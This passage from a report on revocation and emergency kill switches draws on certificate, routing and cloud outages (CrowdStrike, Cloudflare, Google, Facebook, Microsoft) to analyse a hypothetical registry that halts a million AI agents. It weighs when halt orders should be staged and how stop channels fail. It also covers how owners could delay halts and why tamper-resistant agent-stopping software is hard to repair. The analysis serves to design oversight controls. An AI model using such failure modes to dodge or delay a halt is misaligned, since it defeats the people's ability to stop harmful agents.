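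Apple's failure the following year came from a live status check. When a user opens a signed application, macOS may check with Apple's OCSP server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. This lets Apple stop known malware on Macs around the world within minutes. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, the server stopped responding properly for several hours. When users clicked on applications, the icons bounced but the applications did not open, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021).

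Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection would have opened the application normally. But Daring Fireball (2020) explains that the design apparently did not allow for a server that a Mac could reach but did not answer, so the Macs kept waiting. A one-second time limit would have made each launch take a second longer during the outage. It would also have let anyone able to delay Apple's replies get a revoked application to open, but they could already do that by disconnecting the Mac. Engineers who test a fail-open design therefore need to try a slow server as well as an unreachable one.

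### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert had to revoke some customers' certificates, halting part of their business, because of a missing underscore. Customers could prove they controlled a domain by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's entry in the internet's name directory (DigiCert, 2024). For some entries, the value had to begin with an underscore, which DigiCert had left out. Industry rules gave the company 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates, the same deadline as for a stolen private key.

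DigiCert identified 83,267 website certificates and notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. To meet the deadline, customers together would have had to replace nearly one certificate every second. In a timeline published in *DigiCert*, Rowley (2024), a DigiCert employee, reports that many customers did not see the notice in time and some mistook the email for phishing. Most customers did not use software that renews certificates automatically, and some who did still could not replace them within a day.

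One customer, Alegeus Technologies, whose websites employers use to administer healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. It asked for a temporary restraining order, which preserves the situation until a judge can consider the case more fully. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025), a presentation to the industry group that sets the rules for certificates, an applicant must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win in court, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The court granted the order about twenty hours after DigiCert's notice, delaying the revocation of Alegeus's certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

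An hour after the order, DigiCert decided to give all affected customers up to five days. It had also heard from customers that ran critical infrastructure. It tried to separate urgent cases from ordinary ones, but the number of requests overwhelmed its staff. It therefore postponed the remaining revocations until 3 August, except for customers who confirmed they had replaced their certificates. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions to the industry's rules and left DigiCert to weigh the risks. It added that the delay alone would not lead to a penalty.

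A strict 24-hour rule stops authorities from making exceptions for their best customers, and a stolen key may well justify it. The underscore error weakened a check, but that didn't prove anyone had obtained a certificate fraudulently. For an error like that, breaking healthcare and infrastructure services could easily do more harm than waiting five days. But the delay also gave any impostor who had obtained a certificate through the flaw more time to use it.

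The restraining order creates another problem, because a customer that has failed to prepare can now ask a court to delay a revocation meant to protect other people. One commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling customers. That would have avoided the lawsuit but caused the outages the court wanted to prevent. A member of the Chrome team suggested the better remedy of checking each domain in several independent ways when issuing a certificate, so that a flaw found later in one check need not force a revocation.

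### Certificates for internet routes

Certificates can also determine whether traffic reaches a network. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own number. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it serves, and the others send traffic accordingly. A network that announces another network's addresses, by mistake or deliberately, can divert that network's traffic.

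The Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI, guards against this. Regional registries certify who holds each block of addresses. The holder can then sign a record stating which network may announce the block. Networks that use RPKI compare each announcement with these records and sort it into one of three classes:

- valid, if a record covers the addresses and names the announcing network;
- invalid, if records cover the addresses but none of them permits the announcement;
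- unknown, if no record covers the addresses.

Losing some RPKI records can be worse than losing all of them. Networks normally accept unknown routes, because many address holders have never signed a record, but they reject invalid ones. Suppose a provider holds 65,536 addresses, signs a record for all of them, and assigns 256 to a hospital with its own network and its own record. If every record disappears, the hospital's route becomes unknown and traffic keeps flowing, but if only the hospital's record disappears, its route conflicts with the provider's record and becomes invalid. Measurements have found that unstable connections to the servers holding RPKI records do cause some records to go missing.

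An authority could exploit the same effect. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens when an RPKI authority makes a mistake, is compromised by an intruder, or acts under a government's orders. An authority can revoke certificates for the addresses beneath it, so in the example the registry could reissue the provider's certificate without the hospital's 256 addresses. The hospital's record would then no longer be backed by a valid certificate. Another record covering the surrounding block could make the hospital's route invalid, while the provider's other customers stayed online. An earlier paper by the same group, *Impacting IP Prefix Reachability via RPKI Manipulations* (Brogle, Cooper and colleagues, 2013), calls this kind of revocation "surgical".

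This precision limits how many others a justified takedown affects, but it also makes a wrongful one harder to notice. Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *From the Consent of the Routed*, therefore built tools that detect changes that could take addresses offline. They also proposed requiring the consent of everyone who would lose addresses. That requirement would protect the hospital if the registry were coerced, but it would also let a fraudster who had obtained addresses from the registry refuse to give them back.

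### The Orange Spain outage

An intruder caused the first major disruption of this kind using one customer's password. The customer was Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator. LACNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* reports that the intruder found the company's password for the European registry, RIPE NCC, in a public collection of stolen logins. The password was "ripeadmin", and the account did not require a second proof of identity.

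*Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024) gives the timeline for 3 January 2024. The first RPKI changes appeared at 09:38. At about 13:50 the intruder signed records assigning two million of Orange's addresses to a different network. Orange's own announcements became invalid, and other networks began to reject them. By 14:30 the effect on Orange's traffic was severe. The false assignment was gone by about 17:30, and most of Orange's network was reachable again at 19:00. The Record reported that Cloudflare measured a 50% fall in traffic.

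Orange had apparently never used its account to create an RPKI record before that day, according to *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region. That did not protect Orange, because the intruder could create records through the account. APNIC argues that RPKI did not cause the outage any more than a router would if someone stole its login and switched it off. That is fair, but RPKI did increase what a thief could do with the password. As more networks reject invalid routes, RPKI protects better against hijackers, but a false record can also do more damage.

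The intruder did not need access to RIPE NCC's keys, because the registry's portal signed records for any user who logged in. The French engineer Bortzmeyer notes that most European operators that create RPKI records use the portal instead of running their own signing system. RIPE NCC made a second login factor mandatory on 27 March 2024. More than four hours passed between the first changes and the damaging ones, so an alert to Orange's network staff, combined with a waiting period for records that would invalidate an active route, might also have prevented the outage. An operator responding to a hijack would need a way to skip the waiting period.

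### Shorter certificates and lists inside the browser

The certificate industry has responded to unreliable revocation by making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Hicks (2026). Authorities will also have to check more often that applicants control their domains, because the period for reusing an earlier check will eventually fall from 398 days to ten.

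Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, offers much shorter-lived certificates, which last about six days. Industry rules do not require authorities to revoke certificates that last a week or less, because they expire so soon. If all of DigiCert's faulty certificates had been of this kind, letting them expire would have taken about as long as the five-day delay.

Expiry works even when an attacker blocks every status query, but it makes a site depend on renewing in time. The table assumes that browsers never learn of a revocation and that each site renews after two-thirds of a certificate's life. Under these assumptions, someone who steals the current certificate's key can misuse it for, on average, two-thirds of the certificate's life.

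| Certificate life | Average time a thief can use a stolen key | Renewals per year for 1,000 certificates | Longest renewal outage that every site survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 days | about 1,400 | 133 days |
| 200 days | 133 days | about 2,700 | 67 days |
| 100 days | 67 days | about 5,500 | 33 days |
| 47 days | 31 days | about 11,600 | 16 days |
| 6 days | 4 days | about 91,000 | 2 days |

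The tradeoff resembles the one for AI agents' tokens, but over days instead of minutes. If one renewal in 10,000 fails without anyone noticing, an organization with 1,000 certificates loses a site about once every seven years with 398-day certificates and slightly more than once a year with 47-day ones. The failure rate should fall, however, because thousands of renewals are too many to do comfortably by hand, which gives organizations a reason to automate them. Monthly renewals also test the software regularly, which would have helped in DigiCert's case. An extension to the automatic renewal protocol, called ARI, lets an authority tell the software to renew early. After the incident, DigiCert promised to adopt ARI, but it cannot help customers who still renew by hand.

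A 47-day certificate still needs revocation because a thief can do a lot of harm in a month. Browsers increasingly download revocation lists in advance. In 2025 Firefox began using a compressed list that covers nearly all revoked website certificates, and Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service. With a stored list, the thief in the café can't block the check by dropping a query, and would have to stop the browser from receiving updates beforehand. A server fault does no immediate harm because the browser still has its last copy. The browser also no longer tells the authority which sites its user visits. But users depend more on the browser maker, whose mistake in compiling the list could block sites that use many different authorities.

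Short certificates also let an authority halt a site without revoking anything, by declining to renew the site's certificate. The authority might do this because of a sanctions order, a billing dispute or a software fault. With a 47-day certificate and the renewal schedule above, the owner has about 16 days to get a certificate elsewhere. That is usually enough for a public website, because several authorities issue certificates through the same automatic protocol. With a six-day certificate, the owner has two days and needs to have a second authority already set up. If a product accepts only its maker's certificates, its users can't switch to another authority, which is why Firefox users had to wait for Mozilla to repair their add-ons.

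## Outages caused by instant global control channels

The revocation lists that browsers download are configuration data, which changes how a program behaves without replacing the program. Large operators often send such data through a faster channel than new software, with fewer tests. They would normally send a halt signal through this channel as well, because it has to arrive before the harm is done. Several of the largest computer outages of recent years began with one faulty message sent through such a channel.

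### Why configuration travels faster than software

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company released changes until its outages in late 2025. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. The system could automatically reverse a release if something looked wrong. Configuration changes went through Quicksilver, a system that reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Customers' own changes also go through Quicksilver, so a customer under attack can block the attacker almost immediately.

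Security companies have the best reason to release updates quickly. *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (Surfing Complexity, 2019) quotes Cloudflare's account of an earlier outage, in which the company explains that it deliberately let its firewall rules skip the staged release process because they respond to new threats. CrowdStrike made a similar choice for its Falcon sensor, the program that watches customers' computers for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new sensor software went to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules had no such stages, so even customers running an older version could receive them on the first day.

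CrowdStrike accurately describes these rules as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but new data can make a program run instructions it has never run before.

A halt signal is usually also configuration data, such as a flag or an entry on a revocation list. Cloudflare sends kill switch commands through the same global configuration system it uses for other urgent changes. An operator could build a separate channel for halts, but if it carried traffic only in emergencies, everyday use would do little to test it.

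### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks on named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. A detection rule states what to look for in each field. In CrowdStrike's tests, and in the first four rules it sent to customers, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

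At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. A validation program had checked the rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list into memory it could not access, and crashed Windows.

The whole computer crashed because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary program. Security companies accept that risk partly because running in the kernel makes their products harder for malware or a malicious insider to switch off. Software that stops AI agents on the machines they run on needs the same resistance to tampering,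 so it could be just as hard to repair.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, which protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected machines belonged to organizations that provide critical services.

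To repair a computer by hand, someone had to start it in Safe Mode (a minimal version of Windows), delete the faulty file and restart. If BitLocker had encrypted the disk, they also needed the disk's recovery key. CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) told administrators to look up the key in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organization's users and computers. Active Directory runs on Windows servers, so an organization might have had to repair those first if they had crashed too.

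According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Most of the computers recovered with a reboot once the corrected file was available, and staff repaired 729 devices by hand. This suggests that not every affected computer needed hands-on repair, contrary to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). If the same share of all 8.5 million affected computers needed hands-on work, and each took 15 minutes, the repairs would have taken about 180,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of one person's full-time work, all arriving on the same day. The true share surely varied between organizations.

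Tully and colleagues found disruptions during the outage at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor over the internet. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 involved patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Their method can detect that a service has stopped responding but can't identify the cause, so some of these failures may have been unrelated to the outage. Still, one type of failure rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day of the outage.

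Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the outage's cost. It covers only direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must be higher. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it benefits when people take such losses seriously. But its estimate of insured losses, $540 million to $1.08 billion, overlaps with two others reported by Fortune (2024): $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter, and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analysis firm CyberCube.

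The update was meant to gather information about possible attacks. The outage shows how much damage one faulty message can do when millions of machines accept it at once, and that withdrawing the message may not undo the damage. It is not evidence of how often halt orders are wrong, because nobody had ordered a computer to stop. A halt signal can be simpler than a detection rule, which leaves fewer ways for it to crash a computer, but a mistaken halt signal can cause an outage even if all the software works perfectly.

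### Cloudflare's kill switch in December 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 is closer to the subject, because it began with a real stop command. The engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare describes what happened:

1. To inspect larger web requests for signs of an attack, engineers began raising the amount of data held in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB per request. They used the gradual rollout system.
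2. An internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with the kill switch, whose orders go to the whole network at once.
3. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes a server run a further set of rules. The server correctly skipped that step.
4. The server then tried to store the results of the skipped step in an object that did not exist. This caused an error, and visitors saw a blank page instead of the website.

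The bug had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the kill switch on an "execute" rule. It affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software who used the company's managed firewall rules. The error did not occur in the newer version, which Cloudflare had written in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The kill switch order goes out and requests begin to fail |
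| 08:48 | The order has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the order |
| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network and traffic recovers |

The order and its reversal each took about a minute to spread. People spent most of the outage working out what was wrong and deciding what to do. A slower channel might have let them notice the problem while it affected only a few customers, but it would also have delayed the repair.

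The engineers gradually rolled out the change that added something, but they used the instant route to switch off an unneeded tool. Switching off a tool looks safer than adding something, which may be why engineers can be less cautious with a stop command than with a new feature.

### The outage seventeen days earlier

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an earlier and longer outage. Cloudflare scores each web request on how likely it is to have come from a bot. The model that calculates the score needs a file listing the traits to consider, and an automated process sent a new file to the whole network every few minutes. A change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file. The servers had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When the list passed 200, the newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed.

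The older version kept running, but bad data caused it to give all traffic a score of zero. Websites that had chosen to block bots therefore blocked many people as well, which amounted to a large number of false halts.

At first, only part of the database had received the permission change, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's externally hosted status page went down by coincidence. Most traffic returned at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

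Prince's list of remedies includes more global kill switches. A tested switch for the bot detector would have helped only once engineers knew what to turn off. After two hours of diagnosis, they were confident by 13:37 that the file was responsible, so a switch could have shortened the outage by at most 53 minutes.

### Google's red button and the restart that followed

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 is better evidence for kill switches. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud has permission and is within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a quota check to the program and released it region by region. The new code was faulty, but nothing failed during the release because the code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy, and no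 such policy existed until the code was in every region.

On 12 June, Google's systems received a policy with blank fields and copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted. Engineers responded within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Service Control's new policy check had shipped with a "red button" that could disable it, so they could stop the crashes without first writing and testing a fix.

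A single badly written firewall rule caused Cloudflare's outage in July 2019 by using up its servers' processing power, even though the company had deployed the rule only to log requests, not to block them. Traffic fell by 82% until Cloudflare used a "global kill" to remove the firewall rules, according to iTnews' *Rogue regex trips Cloudflare worldwide*. Most customers would have waited longer if it had removed the rules one region at a time.

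The engineer Congdon (2025) concludes from the Google outage that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient", because they cannot replace releasing new code gradually. The recovery supports this view. Smaller regions came back first, but in one of the largest, us-central-1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Google had to limit the restarts, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

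Google said the program lacked randomized exponential backoff. With this technique, each copy waits a random time before retrying, and the range of possible waits grows after each failure. The registry of one million AI agents would need it after a false halt. Suppose the service that issues the agents' tokens can handle 3,300 requests per second. If every agent requests a token at once and retries every second, the service initially receives about 300 times as many requests as it can handle. If the agents spread their first requests randomly over ten minutes, it receives about 1,700 per second, which is within its capacity.

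### Repair tools that depend on the broken system

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance of the private network that connects its data centers. An engineer ran a command to measure the network's capacity, but it disconnected all the data centers. A tool that should have blocked the command failed because of a bug (Facebook, 2021).

An automatic safeguard then made matters worse. Smaller Facebook sites around the world run DNS servers, which give browsers and apps the network address for a name such as facebook.com. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centers, it stops announcing its DNS servers to the internet so that other sites can answer instead. This works well when one site fails. On that day every site lost contact, correctly followed this rule, and stopped announcing its servers at the same time. Nobody had ordered a global halt, but the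 DNS servers were unreachable worldwide even though they were still running.

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, according to *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx). A rule that kept a few DNS sites announcing their routes even when they couldn't reach the data centers would not have restored the apps, which depended on those data centers. But it might have helped the engineers, because losing DNS had also broken many of their internal tools. An employee told NBC News that staff couldn't "even access third-party tools" (quoted in The ISP Column, 2021).

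Facebook's separate emergency network was down too, so the company had to send engineers to the data centers. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considers this tradeoff worthwhile because the security is useful every day and such outages should be rare. That is a reasonable defense of the security measures, but it doesn't explain why the emergency network failed along with the main one.

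During outages at Google and Cloudflare, some people lacked the information or access they needed to respond. Google's status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the company posted its first report about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and it also gave them no warning. In Cloudflare's November outage, customers who were not already logged in could not use the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was also down. During the 2019 outage, some Cloudflare employees could not use the internal control panel because a security feature had disabled the accounts of people who seldom used it. Disabling idle accounts is sensible, but emergency accounts are rarely used, so the people who need them should practice using them.

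Anyone who can halt AI agents needs to be able to reverse the halt without using those agents. If the registry's engineers used agents from the registry to diagnose faults, a mistaken order to stop all one million would stop those too. The engineers would then have to find the mistake by hand, perhaps with skills they had not used for months.

### Why the tests missed these faults

All of these systems had worked under the conditions their operators had tried. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports the same problem at Microsoft in November 2026, when heavy traffic exposed a bug that had been running worldwide for more than three months.

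| Outage | What the operator had not tried | Fault removed after | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | a specific match in the 21st field | 78 minutes | about 99% of sensors online within ten days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | a policy with blank fields | 40 minutes | up to 2 hours 40 minutes in a large region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | a file with more than 200 traits | about 3 hours | all services after about 5 hours 40 minutes |
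| Cloudflare, December 2025 | the kill switch on an "execute" rule | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Facebook, October 2021 | losing the whole private network | not published | about 5 hours 30 minutes |

Facebook had run drills that took a data center or an entire region offline. The drills helped its engineers restore services without a surge in traffic or electricity use, but the company had never simulated the loss of the whole network. Google's separate regions did not contain its fault, because the bad policy reached all of them before anyone could move work to a healthy one.

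An emergency halt is likely to be such an untried condition, because operators rarely test a full shutdown. Suppose the registry's status list normally contains 2,000 disabled agents, and the banks and email providers that read it have reserved space for 10,000. An urgent order to stop 50,000 harmful agents would make the list too long for them to load. Services that crashed would turn away all one million agents, while those that kept using the old list would let the 50,000 harmful agents continue.

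The registry can look for this fault in advance by asking each service to load a list of 100,000 invented agents on a computer that handles no real requests. This test would not show what happens to a hospital or a warehouse when thousands of real agents stop at the same time.

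## Fast halts against staged rollout

After their outages, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both slowed the release of urgent changes by adopting staged rollout. A change goes to a small group first and spreads only if that group stays healthy, so a faulty change breaks a few machines instead of millions. Staged rollout suits halt signals poorly because harm continues during the wait. If the registry orders 50,000 harmful agents to stop, but sends the order to only 500 of them for the first two hours, the other 49,500 keep doing harm during that time.

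### When staging is worth the delay

Let *p* be the chance that a halt signal is faulty, meaning that it does damage its sender did not intend, and let *L* be the loss per agent from a faulty signal. The first stage contains a share *f* of the agents and reveals a fault with probability *d*. Each agent does *h* dollars of harm per hour until it stops, and staging adds an average delay of *T* hours.

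Sending the signal to every agent at once costs an average of *pL* per agent in damage from faults. With staging, the first group still suffers that damage, but the rest escape it if the first stage reveals the fault. Staging therefore saves *pL*(1 − *f*)*d* per agent and costs *hT*, so it is better when

*pL*(1 − *f*)*d* > *hT*.

Suppose one signal in 100 is faulty and a fault costs $5,000 per agent. Suppose also that the first stage includes 1% of agents and reveals 90% of faults, and that staging delays the shutdown by an average of two hours. Staging then saves an average of $44.55 per agent in fault costs. If each agent does $10 of harm an hour, the delay costs $20 per agent and staging is better. At $100 an hour, the delay costs $200 per agent, so the registry should stop every agent at once. The two options break even at about $22 an hour.

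The value of *d* depends on the kind of fault, so staging protects much better against a malformed order than against a wrong decision. Automatic monitoring can easily detect an order that crashes the services reading it. But an agent the registry halted by mistake looks just like one it halted correctly, unless the owner complains in time. If the first stage reveals only 5% of such mistakes, staging saves less than $2.50 per agent.

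The rule also assumes that a faulty signal still stops the harmful agents. But a signal that crashes the services might leave the agents running and block the next shutdown order. If repairs take *R* hours, the loss from a fault rises from *L* to *L* + *hR*. With a 24-hour repair and agents that do $100 of harm an hour, staging saves about $66 per agent, which is less than the $200 cost of the delay. But if one signal in ten were faulty, staging would be better however much harm the agents did, because repairs would add more delay on average than staging.

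The rule also leaves out the fact that simultaneous losses are worse than scattered ones, which favors staging. But a thief who sees the first 500 agents stop may hurry to empty the remaining accounts, which would make delay more harmful than the rule assumes.

### The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare reforms

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had added stages to its release of new detection rules. A rule first goes through canary testing, a trial on a few machines, and then to successively wider groups called deployment rings. After each step, the company collects data from the sensors before widening or reversing the release. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules. A customer who waits accepts a greater risk of attack in return for a lower risk of receiving a faulty rule. This choice would be harder to justify for halt signals, because the owner of a harmful agent could delay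 the halt while the agent harmed other people.

Six days after the outage, CrowdStrike also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list of values, so the same faulty rule would no longer crash Windows. This kind of repair reduces the damage from a fault without adding delay, so it is worth making even for signals that must travel instantly.

Cloudflare's reforms took longer and went further. Cloudflare (2026) announced that in April 2026 it finished a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small". A new tool, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes, releases them gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. It can handle a control flag like the one in the December 2025 outage. Where possible, a server that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good version. If no good version is available,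 the server fails open or closed, depending on which does less damage for that product.

Keeping the last good version protects customers from a corrupt file, but it can cause a missed halt if the rejected file is the registry's new status list. A bank's software should therefore report any rejected list to the registry, so that staff there don't assume the halt has worked.

Cloudflare uses its own products to secure its internal tools, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. The company built backup login routes for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practiced using them. Previously only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools.

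Cloudflare had another outage during the program, in February 2026. An automated job meant to remove unused blocks of customers' internet addresses read an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before engineers reversed the change, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. The disruption lasted six hours. A halt order could fail in the same way, so an order with a blank field for the agents' names should stop no agents rather than all one million.

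### Which changes may skip the stages

Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions, some of which may be unavoidable. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) includes emergency repairs and migrations among the nonstandard changes that will always contribute to outages. An urgent halt is also an emergency measure, so a company that stages every routine change could still send its most disruptive orders by the least tested route.

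Customers' own settings are a reasonable exception, because a customer who blocks the wrong visitors mainly harms their own website. Reversing a recent change is another, because it restores a state that recently worked.

Operators could set in advance the threshold of hourly harm that justifies a fast halt, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. The order to switch off a test tool, which caused Cloudflare's December outage, would not have met that threshold, because the tool was harming nobody. With hourly harm (*h*) close to zero, even a small chance of a fault would have justified a staged rollout.

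### The Microsoft defect that survived for months

A staged rollout can detect only the faults that its first stage triggers. In July 2026 Microsoft began releasing a fix for gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft 365, its email and office services. The new code ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, then brought down much of the email service Exchange Online from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

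Microsoft (2026) blamed a defect that appeared only when three conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, the company had moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto them, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Tests missed the defect partly because Microsoft's labs used less powerful machines than the newest ones in service, where the problem was worse.

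A longer first stage would have helped only if it had included all three conditions. The defect's age also made it harder to remove. Spiker reports that Microsoft's usual ways of reversing a release could not quickly undo such an old change, so engineers had to write a repair during the outage. A security engineer quoted in *Microsoft's outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said there was "nothing to roll back".

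The failure also spread too quickly for people to contain. As servers stopped responding, automated systems moved their traffic to the remaining ones, overloading those too. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-hit locations were handling less than half their normal traffic, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, which pushed connection attempts up to 68% above the expected level and threatened to overwhelm servers as they came back online.

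Staging was more useful during the recovery. Microsoft took groups of servers out of service, repaired them and brought them back gradually. In a statement included in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), the company acknowledged that this took longer but said it helped make the restoration stable.

The outage also disabled a shutdown mechanism. Administrators lost access to dashboards in Intune, which companies use to lock or wipe devices remotely. A company that needed to wipe a stolen laptop that day might have had to wait, even though nobody had attacked Intune and its commands were not at fault.

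### The cost of waiting to patch PHP

Delaying a security patch gives attackers more time. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

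Suppose a website's owner believes that a patch has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, and that a one-day trial on one of many servers would reveal 90% of such faults. The trial saves about $900 on average. If a break-in would cost $1 million, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below about 0.09%. The chance may be that low for a flaw nobody knows how to exploit, but probably not once working attack code is circulating.

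By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Many owners could therefore have safely spent a day testing the patch. But they couldn't have known that in advance, and attacks may have stayed rare partly because so many others patched quickly.

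Waiting doesn't guarantee a safe patch either. On 17 November, nearly four weeks after the PHP fixes came out, the US National Security Agency's classified internal network slowed down. Press reports collected in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) attribute the slowdown to a patch meant to fix the PHP flaws.

### Did rushed fixes cause November's outages?

US officials offered a similar explanation for a series of outages that month. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks were triggering the outages, according to a *Washington Sun* report cited in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). *'A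 failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some patches for flaws discovered by AI caused failures.

The published causes support a narrower claim. Hochstein looked at nine incidents and found that press reports explicitly linked only one, the NSA's, to patching security flaws.

| Outage in November 2026 | Published cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | a hidden defect in a fix from July |
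| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | network overload after work on new equipment in Arkansas |
| Workday, 13 November | a disaster recovery site wrote to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | a software bug in the bank's own systems |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | a patch for the PHP flaws |
| Apple, 17 November | an internal update |
| Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott, 13–17 November | no detailed cause |

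Apple's update or the bank's bug might still turn out to involve a security patch. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes analysts who find the officials' account plausible, but it also quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, who says "no one has fully explained anything". The largest outage fits the account poorly, since Microsoft released its defective fix months earlier and said the incident was unrelated to cyberattacks or AI.

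More patches can cause more outages even if companies test each one as carefully as before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If one fix in 1,000 caused an outage, 60 fixes a month would cause one about every 17 months, while 1,200 would cause more than one a month. In that case, companies would need more testing capacity, because delaying each patch would lengthen the queue.

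### Ways to halt quickly with less risk

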